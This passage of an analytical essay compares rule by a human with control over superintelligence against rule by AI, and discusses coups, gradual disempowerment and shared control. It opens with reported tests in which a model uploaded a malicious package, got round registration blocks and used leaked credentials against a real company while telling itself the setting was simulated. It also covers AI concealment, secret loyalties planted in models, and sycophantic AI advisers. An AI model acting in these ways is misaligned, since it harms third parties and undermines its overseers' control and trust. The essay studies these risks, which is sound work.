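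In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked passwords or similar credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

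Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as what the model believed, but later decided that this conclusion was too hasty. Its researchers restarted the model from points partway through the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

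Anthropic found that the model showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue, and *recklessness*, being willing to cause harm to finish its task. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but assumed, almost without checking, that it was allowed to attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its targets as real. But when researchers reran that moment, it usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

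These incidents don't look like cruelty, which fits Davidson's view that AI systems are unlikely to be sadistic. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. In the tests, the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad.

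The incidents also fit his worry about drives that come from being trained to complete tasks. People can suffer badly under a ruler who has nothing against them. For example, an AI government trying to wipe out a disease with a vaccine might explain away reports that the vaccine was killing people. The incidents also weaken his point about competence, because Claude Mythos 5 was highly capable and still misread evidence that other copies of itself could interpret correctly.

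Newer models did better in a simulated version of the PyPI episode. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan has pointed to a similar trend in the company's general tests, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan added that larger models are more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

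Models that are aware of being tested don't always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These results are encouraging, but the real use was ordinary work, and a model that writes code is in a very different position from one that runs the world.

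Davidson's argument depends more on how far models' good behaviour carries over to new situations than on how nice the models are on average. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which AI systems tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the lack of concealment in Anthropic's four incidents isn't true of AI systems in general. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to find out why they did something.

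Some researchers are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He says that training on human writing produces systems that understand human values "fairly innately". If so, Davidson was probably right that AI systems will share our concepts. But an AI system could understand what people value without caring about it, as a confidence trickster does.

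*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want. Evhub calls it "a pretty close call" and would probably choose Claude, but still worries a great deal about later models. This supports Davidson's comparison of averages for at least one model, but it is weak evidence about an AI that had already escaped its developers' control.

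### What people do with a little power

In a *dictator game*, an experiment on generosity, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel (2011) combined more than a hundred such experiments in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study*. On average, dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money. Around 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave half, and 5 percent gave everything.

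Nobody can punish a dictator in these games for keeping everything, so pure self-interest predicts that all of them would. People are kinder than that, but more than a third still kept everything. In the lottery for a ruler, that would mean a large chance of drawing someone who gives nothing when giving leaves them with less and brings no reward.

The amount people give also depends on what else they could do. In 2007 the economist John List let players in the dictator role take money from the other player as well as give it, and most of them stopped giving. A two-dollar gift to a stranger that may seem generous when the only alternative is giving less may seem foolish when the giver could take five dollars. This matters for a ruler with unlimited options, who could always take instead.

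Dictator games don't show whether more power makes the same person behave worse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They made some participants leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would get. Leaders could choose an option that increased their own pay but reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders chose selfishly more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In another, with 240 participants who played repeatedly, honest people started out less selfish, but honesty didn't protect them from becoming corrupt over time.

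The second experiment also found the most corruption among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone, but this finding is less certain. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* measured three months' worth of testosterone in the hair of 1,002 young adults and found no link with their choices in dictator games and three similar games. The participants weren't leaders with followers, so this result doesn't cast doubt on the effect of power itself.

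*On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) reviews many other findings that point the same way. Powerful people tend to feel less concern for others, read their emotions less accurately, and judge other people's morals more strictly than their own. Brain scans suggest that power makes people mind less when they get more than others. Tobore accepts some weak evidence, though, including a famous claim that standing in a powerful pose changes people's hormones. A larger experiment with 200 participants failed to find that effect in 2015. Much of the other research compares rich people with poor people, who differ in many ways besides power.

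Even the good experiments are very different from ruling the world. Participants control a few dollars for about an hour while researchers watch, and then go home as equals. Small stakes could make people look too kind, because fairness costs them little, or too selfish, because cheating a stranger of three dollars does little harm. A dictator in the laboratory also loses a dollar for each dollar given away, whereas the operator could make everyone comfortable without noticing the cost. The experiments are decent evidence that power makes ordinary people more selfish, but they can't show how selfish someone with that much power would become.

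### Are leaders unusual people?

The operator may differ in character from a random participant in an experiment, because whatever got her into power may have selected for certain traits. Psychologists have measured this kind of selection in ordinary organisations, and it is weaker than the popular image of the psychopathic boss suggests. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva et al., 2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 for narcissism.

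Even a weak correlation between a trait and success at gaining power matters when competition is fierce enough. Suppose that success follows a bell curve and that the world's ruler is the most successful of 8.2 billion people, about 6.3 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.07 between success and psychopathic tendencies, we should expect her to be about 0.4 standard deviations above average in those tendencies. Her chance of being among the most psychopathic 1 percent of people would be about 3 percent, three times the usual chance. With a correlation of 0.16 between success and narcissism, her chance of being among the most narcissistic 1 percent would be about 9 percent.

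These figures are rough because nobody knows whether a pattern found among managers continues at such an extreme. They are probably too low for a human takeover. A manager gets promoted by pleasing colleagues and superiors, but someone who seizes the world must be willing to take away everyone else's power, which many kind people would refuse to do. But someone might also seize power because she believed that an AI or a worse person would otherwise get it.

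### Does safety make rulers better?

In August 2026, two LessWrong writers, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, published a debate about what would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few. They disagreed about whether spreading AI more widely would be more dangerous and about what absolute power would do to a ruler's character.

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that secure power would probably make most people better. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) He accepts that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but blames their circumstances more than their characters. Earlier rulers had to compete for power and could expect death or torture if they lost it. They needed their subjects' labour, and their frightened advisers lied to them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have none of these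 problems.

Many of Herd's examples are about ignorance. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years. Herd thinks bad information and poor management killed far more people under dictators than malice did. He also argues that greed causes cruelty mainly when kindness is expensive. Russian nobles who treated their serfs better would have had less money, and some of the worst abuses happened when nobles faced ruin. Herd says that his knowledge of this period comes entirely from asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence. But a ruler who cares about her subjects even slightly will help them if helping costs her almost nothing, and that point doesn't depend on the example.

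Herd expects that, over decades or centuries, such a ruler would talk with her AI, hear her critics and grow wiser. He puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90 to 99 percent. He gives a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone truly horrible would be among the people most likely to control such an AI and that the result would be horrible too. He stresses that he is very uncertain and would prefer not to build such an AI until people have better plans.

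cousin_it replies with Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908. Leopold treated Belgians well. In the Congo, his agents forced people to collect rubber, and probably millions died from violence, hunger and disease. This is a useful comparison because it holds the ruler's character constant. Belgians had a constitution and a parliament, and the Congolese had no power over him at all. cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power.

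But the two countries differed in other ways. Leopold saw Belgians as his own people, and he wanted the Congo's rubber. Herd answers that the operator would have no such motive, since her AI could produce anything she wanted. cousin_it had expected this answer and pointed to the early United States, which didn't need Native Americans' labour. This made things worse for them because they were in the way. The settlers did want their land, so Herd can still point to greed. But the example shows that rulers may have a reason to harm people they don't need.

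A commenter on Herd's essay judged rulers more harshly, arguing that if they tortured people whenever it brought a small profit, they cared little about those people, and that calling such rulers victims of their incentives excuses them. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter, and that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism. Both are partly right. Someone who harms others for a small gain cares very little about them, but even that much concern could be enough to make a ruler treat people well if doing so required no sacrifice.

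The weakness in Herd's argument is that a superintelligence would make only some kinds of kindness easy. It could make food, medicine and houses so cheap that even a selfish ruler would provide them for everyone. But she would still mind when people mocked her, practised a religion she hates or raised their children in ways that disgust her. Rulers have persecuted people for these things even when doing so cost them money. cousin_it worries that an overlord who wanted to do good might force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to breed a new kind of human, as some Soviet thinkers hoped to. Herd grants that a ruler might interfere with people's culture or minds to win adulation, though he thinks most people would see mind control as plainly evil.

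### An adviser who only says yes

Herd's hopes depend heavily on the AI adviser. He expects a superintelligence to be honest unless someone tells it not to be, because a system that couldn't separate truth from flattery wouldn't be very intelligent. A ruler could order it to soften its criticism, but she would remember giving the order. He thinks anyone strong enough to seize the world would be ashamed to give such an order.

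cousin_it expects rulers to demand a yes-man from the start. He cites the US government's refusal to accept any restrictions on how it used Claude. That example supports his point less than it seems to. A general may want a weapon that never refuses an order and still want accurate reports about where the enemy is. Rulers have stronger reasons to avoid the truth about themselves, and there cousin_it's argument is better. He thinks a ruler surrounded by agreement would drift over the years towards seeing other people as less important, or even less real. Herd admits in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers and to double down on bad decisions, and that they might tell their AI to be sycophantic.

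Claude Mythos 5's behaviour raises a further problem for Herd. Although the model was very capable, in its written reasoning it kept favouring whatever let it finish its task. If the task is to keep a ruler happy, a very intelligent adviser could find excellent reasons for telling her what she wants to hear, even if she never asked it to.

### How much cruelty is too much?

Suppose Herd's estimate of 1 to 10 percent is right. Whether that makes a human ruler better than an AI depends on how bad the horrible cases are. Give a decent life a value of 1, death a value of 0 and lasting torment a value of −k. A human ruler brings torment to everyone with probability x and decent lives otherwise, so the expected value of her rule is 1 − x(1 + k). An AI kills everyone with probability y and otherwise provides decent lives, which is worth 1 − y. The human is better only if

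x(1 + k) < y.

If torment is as bad as a decent life is good, k is 1. With x at 10 percent, the human ruler is then better than any AI with more than a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If torment is nine times as bad as a decent life is good, k is 9, and with x still at 10 percent, she is no better than an AI that is certain to kill everyone. If x falls to 1 percent and k stays at 9, she is better than any AI with more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

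This helps explain why Davidson and his critics disagree. The critics think mostly about extinction, which an AI seems more likely to cause, while Davidson gives a lot of weight to sadism and revenge, which seem more likely in a human. But an AI might also torment people, and a human might kill them. A full comparison would therefore need the probability of each outcome under each kind of ruler, and nobody has good estimates of any of these.

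### Telling the two views apart

Researchers could now test some of the differing predictions that Herd and cousin_it make. Herd predicts that a person with a fixed amount of power will treat others better as that power becomes more secure, while cousin_it predicts that people will treat others worse as the difference in power grows, even if they are perfectly safe. Bendahan and colleagues varied how much power leaders had, and a new experiment could also vary whether followers can remove them. If secure leaders were kinder than insecure ones with equal power, that would support Herd. Tobore cites research in which people with power showed physical signs of feeling threatened when they might lose it. This fits Herd's account, though people who feel threatened don't necessarily treat others badly.

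Historians could make a similar comparison of rulers before and after they beat their rivals. The evidence is mixed. Stalin had defeated his main opponents by the end of 1929, yet his police executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Franco's government executed tens of thousands of people in the years after it won the Spanish Civil War, and far fewer later. Herd could reply, perhaps rightly, that Stalin never felt safe. But if a ruler with that much power still felt threatened, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might too.

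Their disagreement about advisers is easier to test. Researchers could let people in positions of authority choose between a blunt AI adviser and a flattering one, and see whether they kept the blunt one after it criticised them. If most did, Herd's picture of a ruler who learns from her critics would be more believable.

Human and AI rulers have to be compared using different kinds of evidence. Researchers can put thousands of copies of an AI in a simulated position of power and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did with the PyPI episode. They can't do this with a politician, but she has a record of decades of real decisions, made before anyone offered her control of the world. The AI's record is much shorter, and the AI may have recognised many of the tests as tests.

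## Should power over advanced AI be held by few people or by many?

Nobody can reliably predict how the operator would treat the people she rules. Earlier rulers were hard to predict too, but they needed soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse. An obedient AI could replace both, so the question of who should control it differs somewhat from the old question of who should govern.

### Why rulers have needed their subjects

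Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they need them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. A state that depends on taxes benefits from productive taxpayers, and one that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where this kind of investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

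Officials can also refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals alarmed the public and Congress, and Nixon resigned within ten months. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this episode as an example of how people check leaders by refusing.

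Replacing people with AI would weaken this check even if the AI sometimes refused. Suppose a general orders 10,000 soldiers to surround the parliament, and each soldier independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. About 1,000 will refuse, which may be enough to wreck the plan. Now suppose the general sends 10,000 robots that all run the same model, which has a 10 percent chance of refusing. There is a 90 percent chance that every robot obeys. Real soldiers influence one another, so their refusals aren't independent either, but their decisions vary more than those of identical robots.

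### How a few people could seize a country

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such an AI could be *singularly loyal*, meaning it obeys one person or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots will therefore obey some illegal orders, so the head of state could use them to carry out a coup, even though nobody intended to make one possible.

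AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that develop his company's next model to make it serve him while it appears to serve its users. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might later run an army's drones. Inspectors could miss the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could search the model's training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

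A few people might also have *exclusive access* to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and a few months could matter a great deal once AI does all the work of AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after that point. A company four months ahead of its rivals could then have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a model from three years earlier that struggled to write a coherent page.

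One of these dangers can lead to another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey only him can have them plant a secret loyalty without any human employee finding out, and a president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser can ask it how to get robots loyal to him into the army. Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

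Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would try any of this. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers have mostly stayed loyal to the constitution. They admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. They still expect safeguards to help, because many people would seize power if they were given the opportunity but wouldn't work to create one.

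### When nobody seizes power

People could also lose control without a coup, through the gradual disempowerment that GideonF's post started from. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this might happen. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People earn money by producing things and spend it on things they want, so the economy mostly makes what people want. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would have much less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to serve them.

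Governments might also come to depend less on their citizens if they were funded by taxes on AI companies. Countries that live on oil money depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their rulers can often ignore most citizens as long as they look after the army and the rich. Giving everyone a share of the AI money could make this worse, because citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

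People could lose influence to AI through steps that each look sensible. A company that lets AI make its investment decisions might beat one that waits for a human committee. A minister might ask an AI which law to pass, then how to write it, and eventually what the existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues think people could keep voting and politicians could keep holding office while neither had much influence on what happened.

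This possibility makes the choice between few and many harder. A dictator at least has control, but in this case even the people nominally in charge have lost it. Spreading AI among many owners could speed up that loss, because they would be caught in the competitive trap that GideonF describes. A single ruler could order everyone to slow down, but she could also hand her decisions to her AI, and nobody could stop her.

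Governments may serve people even when they don't need their work. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy. However, Norway held free elections long before it found oil, and its voters can rely on judges, police and soldiers who would probably resist a government that cancelled an election. If AI replaced those people too, the vote might not be enough to make a government serve its citizens.

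### How few people control AI today?

Stead and Hobbs count concentration of power as extreme only if it becomes entrenched, and they describe several ways that could happen. For example, a leader might no longer need generals or senior officials, or a country might get so far ahead that no rival could challenge it.

So far the evidence is mostly about who could acquire that much power. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

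The few companies behind these figures depend on one another, which limits how much any of them controls. Nvidia designs chips that TSMC makes, and TSMC uses machines from the Netherlands. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could all bargain with the leading AI country because replacing their factories would take years. Each of them can delay AI development but cannot control it alone. They would lose this bargaining power if one country learned to make everything in the chip supply chain itself.

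Power over the world as a whole is also less concentrated than power over AI. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world economy and no company for even 1 percent. But almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Hadshar thinks AI could make things more equal if competition kept putting better models in ordinary people's hands, but worries that it will do the opposite, and too fast for institutions to adapt.

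### The case for keeping AI in few hands

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that a single ruler with ASI would be less dangerous than millions of people with the same technology. He is worried about AI that can invent new weapons and build better AI, and thinks current models that anyone can download probably make the world safer. Separately, he hopes that secure power would improve the ruler's character.

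A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but the owner of such an AI could use it to get a more powerful AI, and then a weapon that nobody had prepared for. Herd's examples include engineered viruses, tiny assassination drones and asteroids steered into the Earth. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, peaceful owners will lose to ruthless ones, which Herd calls "survival of the most vicious".

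Suppose a billion people have an AI of this kind, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, would use it to try to kill everyone. For the world to have a 90 percent chance of surviving all their attacks, its defences must stop each one with 99.99 percent reliability. If only ten people chosen at random have the AI, the chance that any of them is an attacker is about 1 in 100,000. The people who get such an AI won't be a random sample, but they would have to be far worse than average to cancel out a difference that large.

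Herd doesn't think that letting everyone have the AI but forbidding them to build weapons would solve the problem. Someone would have to enforce the ban by watching every computer and workshop where people could break it. As equipment gets smaller and cheaper, the surveillance would have to become more detailed. Whoever ran it would know almost everything about everyone and could use that knowledge to rule them, so an attempt to spread power would end up concentrating it.

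Herd himself suggests a way this argument might fail. Encryption and AI systems that anyone could inspect might let several parties jointly check whether a workshop was building a weapon, without revealing anything else about it. If this worked, preventing attacks wouldn't require a ruler. But nobody knows how to do it for the whole planet, and Herd doesn't claim to.

### Can defences keep up?

cousin_it replies that technology improves for defenders too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find a cure, and a police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone. Nuclear weapons and asteroids are harder to hide, so a government with a powerful AI would probably notice them. Taking over the world might get no easier, because the world would keep getting better at protecting itself.

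A commenter objected that this is a bet on defenders winning against every kind of weapon. If there are 20 kinds, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of having a good defence, the chance that all 20 have one is only 36 percent. People can also remain at risk long after a defence exists. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but people went on catching the disease naturally until 1977.

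The two writers disagree less than they seem to. cousin_it's examples rely on the police and the US National Security Agency, so even in the world cousin_it prefers, governments would have stronger AI than citizens. Citizens would use theirs to look after themselves and to resist on a small scale, an idea similar to some Americans' belief that privately owned guns make tyranny harder. Herd doubts this would work against a government with a superintelligence, which could put down any revolt. He accepts that resistance might force a tyrant to use more violence to stay in power, but that would do little to help the people resisting.

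They also agree that a handful of rival rulers could be very dangerous. cousin_it thinks a ruler who spends money on ordinary people will fall behind one who spends it all on competing. Herd thinks rivals under threat would take drastic actions. So even if one ruler is too few and a billion owners are too many, the safest number may not be somewhere in between.

### Did democracy end famine in India?

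cousin_it's main evidence for spreading power comes from India. Famines regularly killed millions of people there under British rule, and cousin_it says they stopped at once when India became independent in 1947 and never came back.

The economist Amartya Sen made the general version of this claim famous. In *Insurance Against Famine*, Sen (1998) wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, he argued that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that elections, opposition parties and newspapers force it to make that effort. According to ThePrint, Sen regards the Bengal famine, four years before British rule ended, as India's last substantial one.

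The change was less sudden than cousin_it suggests. The British had introduced rules for famine relief in the 1880s, and between the early 1900s and the Bengal famine of 1943, India had no famine on that scale. Hunger also continued after independence. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tests Sen's claim against the state of Bihar, which officially declared a famine in 1967, when India had both elections and independent newspapers. People still disagree about how many died there and whether the famine was bad enough to count as "substantial".

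Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, reported that drought had left families in Rajasthan and Orissa eating bark and grass while the government held more than 50 million tons of surplus grain. About 350 million Indians went to bed hungry every night. Amartya Sen had never claimed that democracy would prevent this kind of hunger. In 1989, he and the economist Jean Drèze had estimated that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's great famine of 1958 to 1961 did.

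It is also hard to say which countries count as democracies. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, whose government harassed journalists and treated the opposition brutally. The opposition still won local elections and seats in parliament, and nearly won a presidential election. If every hungry country with flawed elections is classed as not a real democracy, Sen's claim that famines don't occur in democracies becomes true by definition.

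These criticisms still allow a weaker claim, that governments that can lose elections have a strong reason to prevent deaths that are sudden and visible enough to embarrass them, and a weaker one to prevent slow deaths that nobody reports. This is a good argument for letting many people remove a ruler who controls a superintelligence, but a weak one for giving each of them a superintelligence, since independence gave Indians votes and newspapers rather than new weapons.

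### Trading with people who disagree

Another argument for spreading power is that many people with different goals could get most of what they want by making deals. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill develop this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the same essay series, *Better Futures*. In their example, most people want an ordinary pleasant civilisation, while a minority wants to fill as much of space as possible with happy beings. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies, both would think the result nearly perfect.

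Even groups that expect to win a struggle might prefer a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who value untouched nature, and people who want to reduce animal suffering. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning total control, and a compromise would give each of them 70 percent of what it wants. Fighting would get each side only 50 percent on average, so both should accept the compromise. But a side with a 90 percent chance of winning would demand better terms, and a ruler who has already won doesn't need to bargain.

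Nobody will bargain with a view's supporters, either, unless at least one of them has power. If 1 percent of people hold some view and a lottery picks one ruler, there is a 1 percent chance that she holds it. If the lottery picks 100 people to share power, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them does, and with 1,000 people it is almost certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore list concentration of power among the main obstacles to a very good future. If a minority view like this were right about something important, a single ruler would probably never act on it.

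Herd could answer that it doesn't matter who rules if everyone would agree after enough thought. He expects most people to end up with roughly the same outlook, which would favour everyone's freedom and happiness while leaving plenty for their own projects. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of their early readers also thought a dictator would work out what is good and then do it. They disagree with those readers because even two people who cared only about happiness could differ over which experiences are happiest, and so over what to do with a galaxy. People agree now about health and wealth partly because these are useful for nearly any goal. They might agree much less once everyone had as much of both as they wanted.

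When groups can trade, they can also threaten one another. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care handed over their resources. If more groups have power, more of them could make threats, and carrying out even a few could ruin much of what trade had gained. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that threats could make some of these futures worse than extinction. So their argument supports spreading power only if people can also stop one another from making threats.

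### Sharing decisions without sharing weapons

Herd's argument is mostly about how many people have a dangerous AI, while Sen's evidence is about how many people can overrule those who govern. These numbers can differ. Power could be spread by giving a billion people each an AI that obeys only them, or by having one AI that acts only when a majority of a large assembly agrees. Herd's worry about lone attackers applies only to the first arrangement. He also says that a small group controlling a superintelligence would be much better if a democratic process directed it.

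Suppose ten people control a superintelligence, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being someone who would use it to do terrible things. The rule for making decisions then matters enormously:

| Rule | Chance that bad members can misuse the AI | Chance that bad members can block a good use |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten can act alone | 40% | Almost zero |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
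| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 40% |

Requiring joint authorisation is therefore very effective in theory. Davidson and colleagues recommend something like it for armies, so that no single person can command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Orders would need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps judges could veto them. The group also wants several companies to supply the AI, so that one secret loyalty couldn't spread through the whole army.

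They recommend sharing other abilities to different degrees. Nearly everyone could have an AI that gives good strategic advice. Developers should give AI that finds security flaws first to the people who protect important systems, and to everyone else only once the flaws are fixed. Only a few government bodies, but never just one, should oversee AI that designs weapons. This seems more sensible than looking for a single right number of people to control AI.

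The main objection to joint authorisation is that the people who share control may not be independent. If a president appoints all ten and dismisses anyone who disagrees, the chance of misuse goes back up to roughly the chance that the president is bad. Rules that seem to require several people can also leave one person in charge. American missile crews work in pairs so that no officer can launch a missile alone, but the president alone can order the launch. The ten could become friends, or decide that they would all be better off ruling together. Everyone else would then live under an oligarchy that they could no more remove than the operator's subjects could remove her.

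### An AI that refuses to help

If nobody can safely have an obedient superintelligence, developers could try to build a value-aligned one that refuses to help anyone seize power. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to take part in coups or plant secret loyalties in other systems. An AI like this could replace soldiers and officials and still refuse orders, as they can.

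It is hard to decide what the AI should refuse. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won an election, and the courts disagree about who won. An AI army that obeys either candidate may be helping with a coup. If it obeys neither, it may let the side with more armed supporters win. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they have read the news and talked to their families. Davidson and colleagues note that an AI will often know much less about what is going on, and that people could feed it false reports.

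Whoever writes the rules an AI follows would gain some of the power that its operator had lost. Companies mostly write these rules now, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. A legislature would have a better claim to write them because voters could remove its members, but the party in power might write rules that made it harder to vote out. Several developers could train their models on different rules, which would at least keep one author's mistake from affecting every model.

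Better rules also wouldn't settle who may retrain the AI. Developers who can retrain it can remove its refusals, but if nobody can retrain it, the AI has the final say over when people may change their government. Retraining could require the agreement of many independent people, including some from opposing parties and other countries. But that is joint authorisation again, with the same risk that those people won't stay independent.

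### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a more ambitious answer in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, instead of obeying its makers or following a list of values they had chosen. It would act where those improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky hoped this would leave people with no reason to fight over who built the AI, since it would do the same thing whoever built it.

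If it worked, this would protect people against a selfish ruler better than most proposals. It would also protect them from their own mistakes, which majority rule doesn't do. Yudkowsky later wrote that it was too complicated to attempt with the first advanced AI.

The main objection is that people's wishes might have little in common even after being improved. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about convergence apply here too. They point out that any method of improving someone's wishes involves choices about which arguments count as persuasive and how far the person may move from their original views. Different choices could lead the same person to different conclusions. The programmers would have to choose a method and whose wishes to include, which would give them a great deal of influence over the result even if they tried to avoid it.

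People also couldn't check the result. If the AI announced that humanity's improved self wanted to abolish private property, most living people might be horrified, and the AI could reply that they would agree if they were wiser. That might be true, but a ruler who had tampered with the AI would say the same thing. Unless people could reject the AI's conclusions, they might get what they would ideally want without having any control.

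### Going slower

People wouldn't have to choose between these options so soon if AI developed more slowly. Herd and cousin_it would both rather not build a superintelligence at all than give it to one person or to everybody. Slowing down would give governments time to learn whether defences can keep up, and citizens time to object.

The usual objection to slowing down is that a country may lose to one that doesn't. MacAskill replies that countries would face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both go slowly. A country that cheats gains 5 in the first year, but the other then retaliates and both gain only 1 a year afterward. If each country values next year's gains at a fraction d of this year's, going slowly is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Going slowly is at least as good whenever d is one half or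 more, so countries that care enough about the future should keep the agreement.

That conclusion depends on the other country being able to retaliate. If a year of cheating produced a superintelligence that let the cheater keep gaining 5 every year, cheating would be worth 5/(1 − d), which is always more than 3/(1 − d). MacAskill expects spies to discover cheating quickly. They could probably spot new power stations and chip factories, but they might miss a better algorithm running on computers a country already had.

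MacAskill also thinks countries might agree to share the benefits of AI, because a guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous fortune is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. This is true for a country that mainly wants to be rich. A leader who wanted to dominate a rival might still gamble, since sharing the money would not achieve that.

Slowing down could also concentrate power. The simplest way to prevent a race is to have only one project, but MacAskill warns that a single project could turn into something like a world government. He would want several companies within the leading country to share power, or else a coalition of democracies or a worldwide project. He also recommends making any new arrangement temporary, as governments did with Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They set it up under interim agreements and began negotiating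 permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later.

An expiry date on control of a superintelligence would give everyone else a chance to renegotiate. But when that date came, the people running the project might be able to defy governments, which Intelsat couldn't have done when its interim agreements ran out.
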